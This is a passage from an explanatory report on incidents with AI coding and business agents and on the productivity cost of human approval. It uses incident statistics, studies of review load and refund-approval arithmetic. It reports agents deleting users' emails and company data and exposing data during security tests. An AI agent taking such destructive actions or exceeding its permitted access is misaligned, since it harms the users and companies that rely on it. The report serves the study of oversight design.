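Users also need a way to stop the agent that works outside their conversation with it. Yue, for example, might have been able to use her phone to stop the deletions by withdrawing the agent's access in her email account's settings. Backups limited the losses in the Replit and Baude cases even though nobody had predicted the failures. They worked because the agent couldn't delete them, but they would not have helped the companies whose data the security tests exposed.

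### Why these reports can't give a rate

The 290 reports can't show how often agents cause damage or which product is safest, because people don't file reports when an agent does a task correctly. Claude Code appears in 97 of them and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product, what they use it for, and where they complain.

Comparing incident reports with usage data can't show whether turning off approval prompts adds risk. Automatic approval was a contributing cause in 28% of the reports, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026. These similar shares would suggest almost no added risk if they were comparable. But the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that never harmed anyone, and users may have chosen bypass mode for safer work.

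Reports also leave out the successes of human review, because a clerk who notices a bad refund draft and deletes it has no incident to report. They also miss harm that nobody discovers. In 8% of the file cases where the user's awareness was known, the affected user never noticed, and the case became public only because security researchers reported it. The true share is probably higher, since undiscovered leaks can't appear in the collection.

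Dramatic cases spread quickly, sometimes before anyone has established what happened. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show weeks before its premiere. The programme director of TV4, the broadcaster, replied that no AI agent had acted independently. She attributed the deletion to the "human factor" and "not AI", and said the big problem was a failed backup. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported TV4's response as a denial. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that even the words "not AI" did not rule out AI involvement.

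People may disagree about who was responsible even when no one disputes that an agent was involved. In April, the founder of the software company PocketOS blamed an agent and its suppliers for the loss of three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that much of the online reaction blamed the founder instead. A founder, a supplier and a broadcaster each have reasons to prefer a particular explanation, and outsiders rarely get the full logs.

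Anthropic's search of its security tests comes closest to providing an incident rate, because it also counted runs without incidents. The three incidents it first found involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Little can be inferred from this rate about ordinary use, since the models were instructed to attack something and had fewer safeguards than customers get. But a company could use the same method on its own agents by searching a fixed period of logs and counting every session, whether or not anyone complained.

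## What oversight costs in output

The controls that would have prevented these incidents also reduce output on days when nothing goes wrong. People spend seconds deciding and lose concentration, agents sit idle until someone answers, reviewers block harmless work, and somebody has to maintain the rules. A measure that reduces one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or move them to a later stage of the job.

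### Where the time goes

The decisions themselves take little time. By the earlier estimate, a typical Claude Code user makes 200 decisions a week over 20 hours of use. At 15 seconds each, which is within the range people took in the approval experiments, the decisions take 50 minutes, or about 4% of the 20 hours.

A prompt that breaks a programmer's concentration can cost far more than the time spent answering it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. At $40 an hour, 10 minutes of recovery costs $6.67, 40 times as much as a 15-second decision. Most prompts can't be this disruptive, though, because recovering from 200 of them would take 33 hours a week. The long recovery times are more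 plausible for someone who has to leave other work to answer than for someone already watching the agent, who has little to recover from.

Agents spend much of their time waiting, but often for their next instruction rather than an approval. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers for *TraceLab*. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, reports that waiting for a person made up 64% of total session time, even when each pause was counted as an hour at most. These waits came between requests, with a median of 1.4 minutes, and one in 10 lasted more than 15 minutes. Within a request, approval, start-up and scheduling together added at most 1.4 seconds to the average Codex tool call. If many of these developers had turned approval prompts off, that average understates the delay for those who left them on.

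*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found similar idleness in a day's traffic from a deployed coding agent. Half of its 35,037 sessions were active for no more than about 20% of their lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and 10 minutes. The pauses included waits for approval, instructions and other agents. The system kept each processed conversation ready for only five minutes, after which the model had to process it again, and this repeated work made up an estimated 31.5% of the sessions' model costs. Taking six minutes to answer a prompt therefore raises the cost of the job as well as delaying it.

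How much output agents lose to blocked actions depends heavily on the controls. Automated reviewers rarely stop an agent for long, but Gomes and McPeak report that some of Cursor's enterprise customers previously had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Some of those blocks may have been correct.

Rules also have to be maintained. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) is a set of customer interviews on Anthropic's own blog. In it, a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described this work as a tedious cycle of curating lists of approved commands by hand. The interviews include no figures for the work involved.

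A sandbox can still eliminate many permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced them by 84% in the company's internal use. That would cut the 200 weekly decisions to 32 and save 42 minutes of deciding. The saving could be larger if the eliminated prompts would have broken someone's concentration, or smaller if the remaining ones are the hardest to judge. Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the comparison.

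### The claim of 25% more pull requests

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to a project). Anthropic did not say what period the figure covers, how many developers it includes or how it was measured.

A 25% gain in output is possible. To achieve it in the same 20 hours, a programmer has to save the equivalent of four hours. Eliminating all 200 decisions saves 50 minutes. If one prompt in 10 also disrupted concentration for 10 minutes, avoiding those disruptions saves another 3 hours and 20 minutes, for a total of 4 hours and 10 minutes.

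But the figure can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose whether to turn it on, and keen users of a new tool may already produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at a software company were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they started using the tools. A much smaller existing gap between auto mode's users and everyone else could account for the whole 25%.

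Anthropic could get a better estimate by studying its own change of defaults. Auto mode became the default for Team plans in August, while Enterprise plans still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare each developer's output before and after the change, using developers whose default hadn't changed yet as a control. This would remove most of the self-selection bias.

The customers' accounts suggest that longer runs matter more than the seconds saved on each prompt. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once, and described an agent that worked from 10 pm to 5 am and left three pull requests. These anecdotes come from satisfied customers whom the vendor selected. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but an agent can work for a long time without producing anything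 useful.

### The queue moves to final review

From January 2024 to April 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same months whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI and some other methods gave smaller effects. The company was also probably a favourable case, since it had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

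Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

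The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence of safety, because the reversal rate doesn't capture security holes, gradual decay or faults nobody has noticed yet.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in public projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI involvement, but fewer than 30% of those from operators of fleets of agents. Part of that gap predates the agents, since people reviewed only about 50% of the same operators' pull requests in early 2024.

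This research shows what can happen when code arrives faster than people can review it, though none of it tested removing approval prompts. Suppose a team's agents produce 20 pull requests a day and its reviewers can properly read 20. If removing prompts raises output by 25%, five more arrive each day. After 20 working days, 100 are waiting, unless the reviewers read faster or approve some unread. A team with spare review capacity for those five would get the full benefit.

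The gains also shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compares how their output changed. The table gives the cumulative effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work independently.

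| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose a stage's output is 1 ÷ ∛(1/(2*A*³) + 1/(2*H*³)), where *A* is the AI-written work coming in, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. The cubes follow from the elasticity, but the equal weights are an assumption. If human effort stays the same, doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of AI-written work raises it by only 26%.

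Review is only one possible bottleneck, since people also have to decide what to build and when to release it. Each release can also contain more changes than before, so counting releases may understate the gain. However, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several marketplaces but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Their data don't cover software that companies build for internal use.

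Final review also can't replace every approval, because a command can delete a database or leak a password without leaving any trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code were evidently only slightly more careful with the agent's actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others.

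Developers in the survey were positive about agents overall, and 83% said agents reduced their workload. But 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. The sample isn't representative, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people finished suspiciously fast.

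### When approval pays at the refund desk

A shop that uses an agent to pay refunds can compare these costs with the losses that approval prevents. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a month, averaging $64, and 20 of them are bad. The shop considers having a clerk approve each refund. Each check takes a minute because the clerk has to open the ticket and the order.

Checking 1,000 refunds takes nearly 17 hours and costs $667 at $40 an hour. If the clerk also wrongly refuses 1% of the 980 good refunds, and each mistake costs $15 in complaints and extra work, that adds $147, for a total of $814.

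If the clerk catches a share *r* of the 20 bad refunds and each would have cost the shop *S* dollars, approval prevents a loss of 20 × *r* × *S* dollars. That equals the $814 cost of approval when *S* is about $41 divided by *r*.

| Catch rate | Bad refunds stopped, of 20 | Loss prevented at $64 each | Net result | Approval pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | $1,024 | $210 gain | $51 |
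| 60% | 12 | $768 | $46 loss | $68 |
| 39% | 7.8 | $499 | $315 loss | $104 |
| 13.6% | 2.7 | $174 | $640 loss | $299 |

The 80% catch rate is the assumption from the earlier arithmetic. The other rates are close to those measured in experiments with people who judged an assistant's actions one by one, programmers looking for silent faults, and Anthropic's testers. None of them were refund clerks, so the shop would have to measure its own rate, for instance with planted errors. At these costs, requiring approval for every $64 refund saves money only if the clerk catches more than about 64% of the bad ones. At a 39% catch rate, approval costs more than it saves for any refund within the agent's $100 limit.

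Rushing the checks doesn't help if it makes the clerk careless. A one-minute check that catches 80% of bad refunds is worth its cost for refunds above $51. A 15-second check that catches only 13.6% costs less than half as much, but is worth its cost only for refunds above $115.

Interruptions matter about as much. If each request interrupts the clerk's other work and adds two minutes, the break-even size at an 80% catch rate rises from $51 to $134. Approving refunds in batches avoids most of this, but customers then wait a few hours for their money.

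The threshold is even more sensitive to the share of bad refunds. If one in 1,000 is bad, the one-minute check at 80% pays for itself only on refunds above about $1,020. The earlier threshold of $210 was lower because it was based on a 15-second check and no wrongly refused refunds.

An agent can still be useful even where human approval isn't worth its cost. If a clerk takes five minutes to handle a refund from scratch, 1,000 refunds take about 83 hours. If a clerk instead spends about a minute reviewing each refund the agent prepares, the agent saves about 67 hours.

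Approval is still easily worth the time for an email containing the customer file. Even a two-minute check with a 13.6% catch rate saves more than it costs if more than about one such email in 100,000 would cause a $1 million leak.

### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic objects that such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather regulators focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI add that friction can be dangerous, because frustrated users give agents full access or write very broad rules. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, but the low catch rate of Anthropic's testers and the widespread use of bypass mode support it.

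Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, which Anthropic cites, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy. A more moderate view accepts autonomous agents but keeps people in charge of high-stakes decisions, however much this reduces output. The productivity studies help this case because they measure pull requests and releases, not the value of the work. A single leaked customer file could cost a company more than years of faster refunds would save.

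Many users of agents want to keep some approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic gives similar advice for high-stakes systems. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, told Vorwerck that they use auto mode for most work but verify each tool call by hand on live infrastructure, because "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

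The two positions are compatible if rules require approval only for a short list of actions. The approval experiments suggest that people check a few serious requests better than a stream of routine prompts, and reviewing only a few also takes little time. The requirement could still fail if the approver lacks the time or authority to refuse, in which case it would mainly determine who gets blamed.

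He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Agreeing on which changes need review is hard, because a company with an output target has a reason to keep that list short.

The list may also need to be longer outside programming. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A company in those fields can't safely drop approvals and rely on a later test to catch the mistakes.
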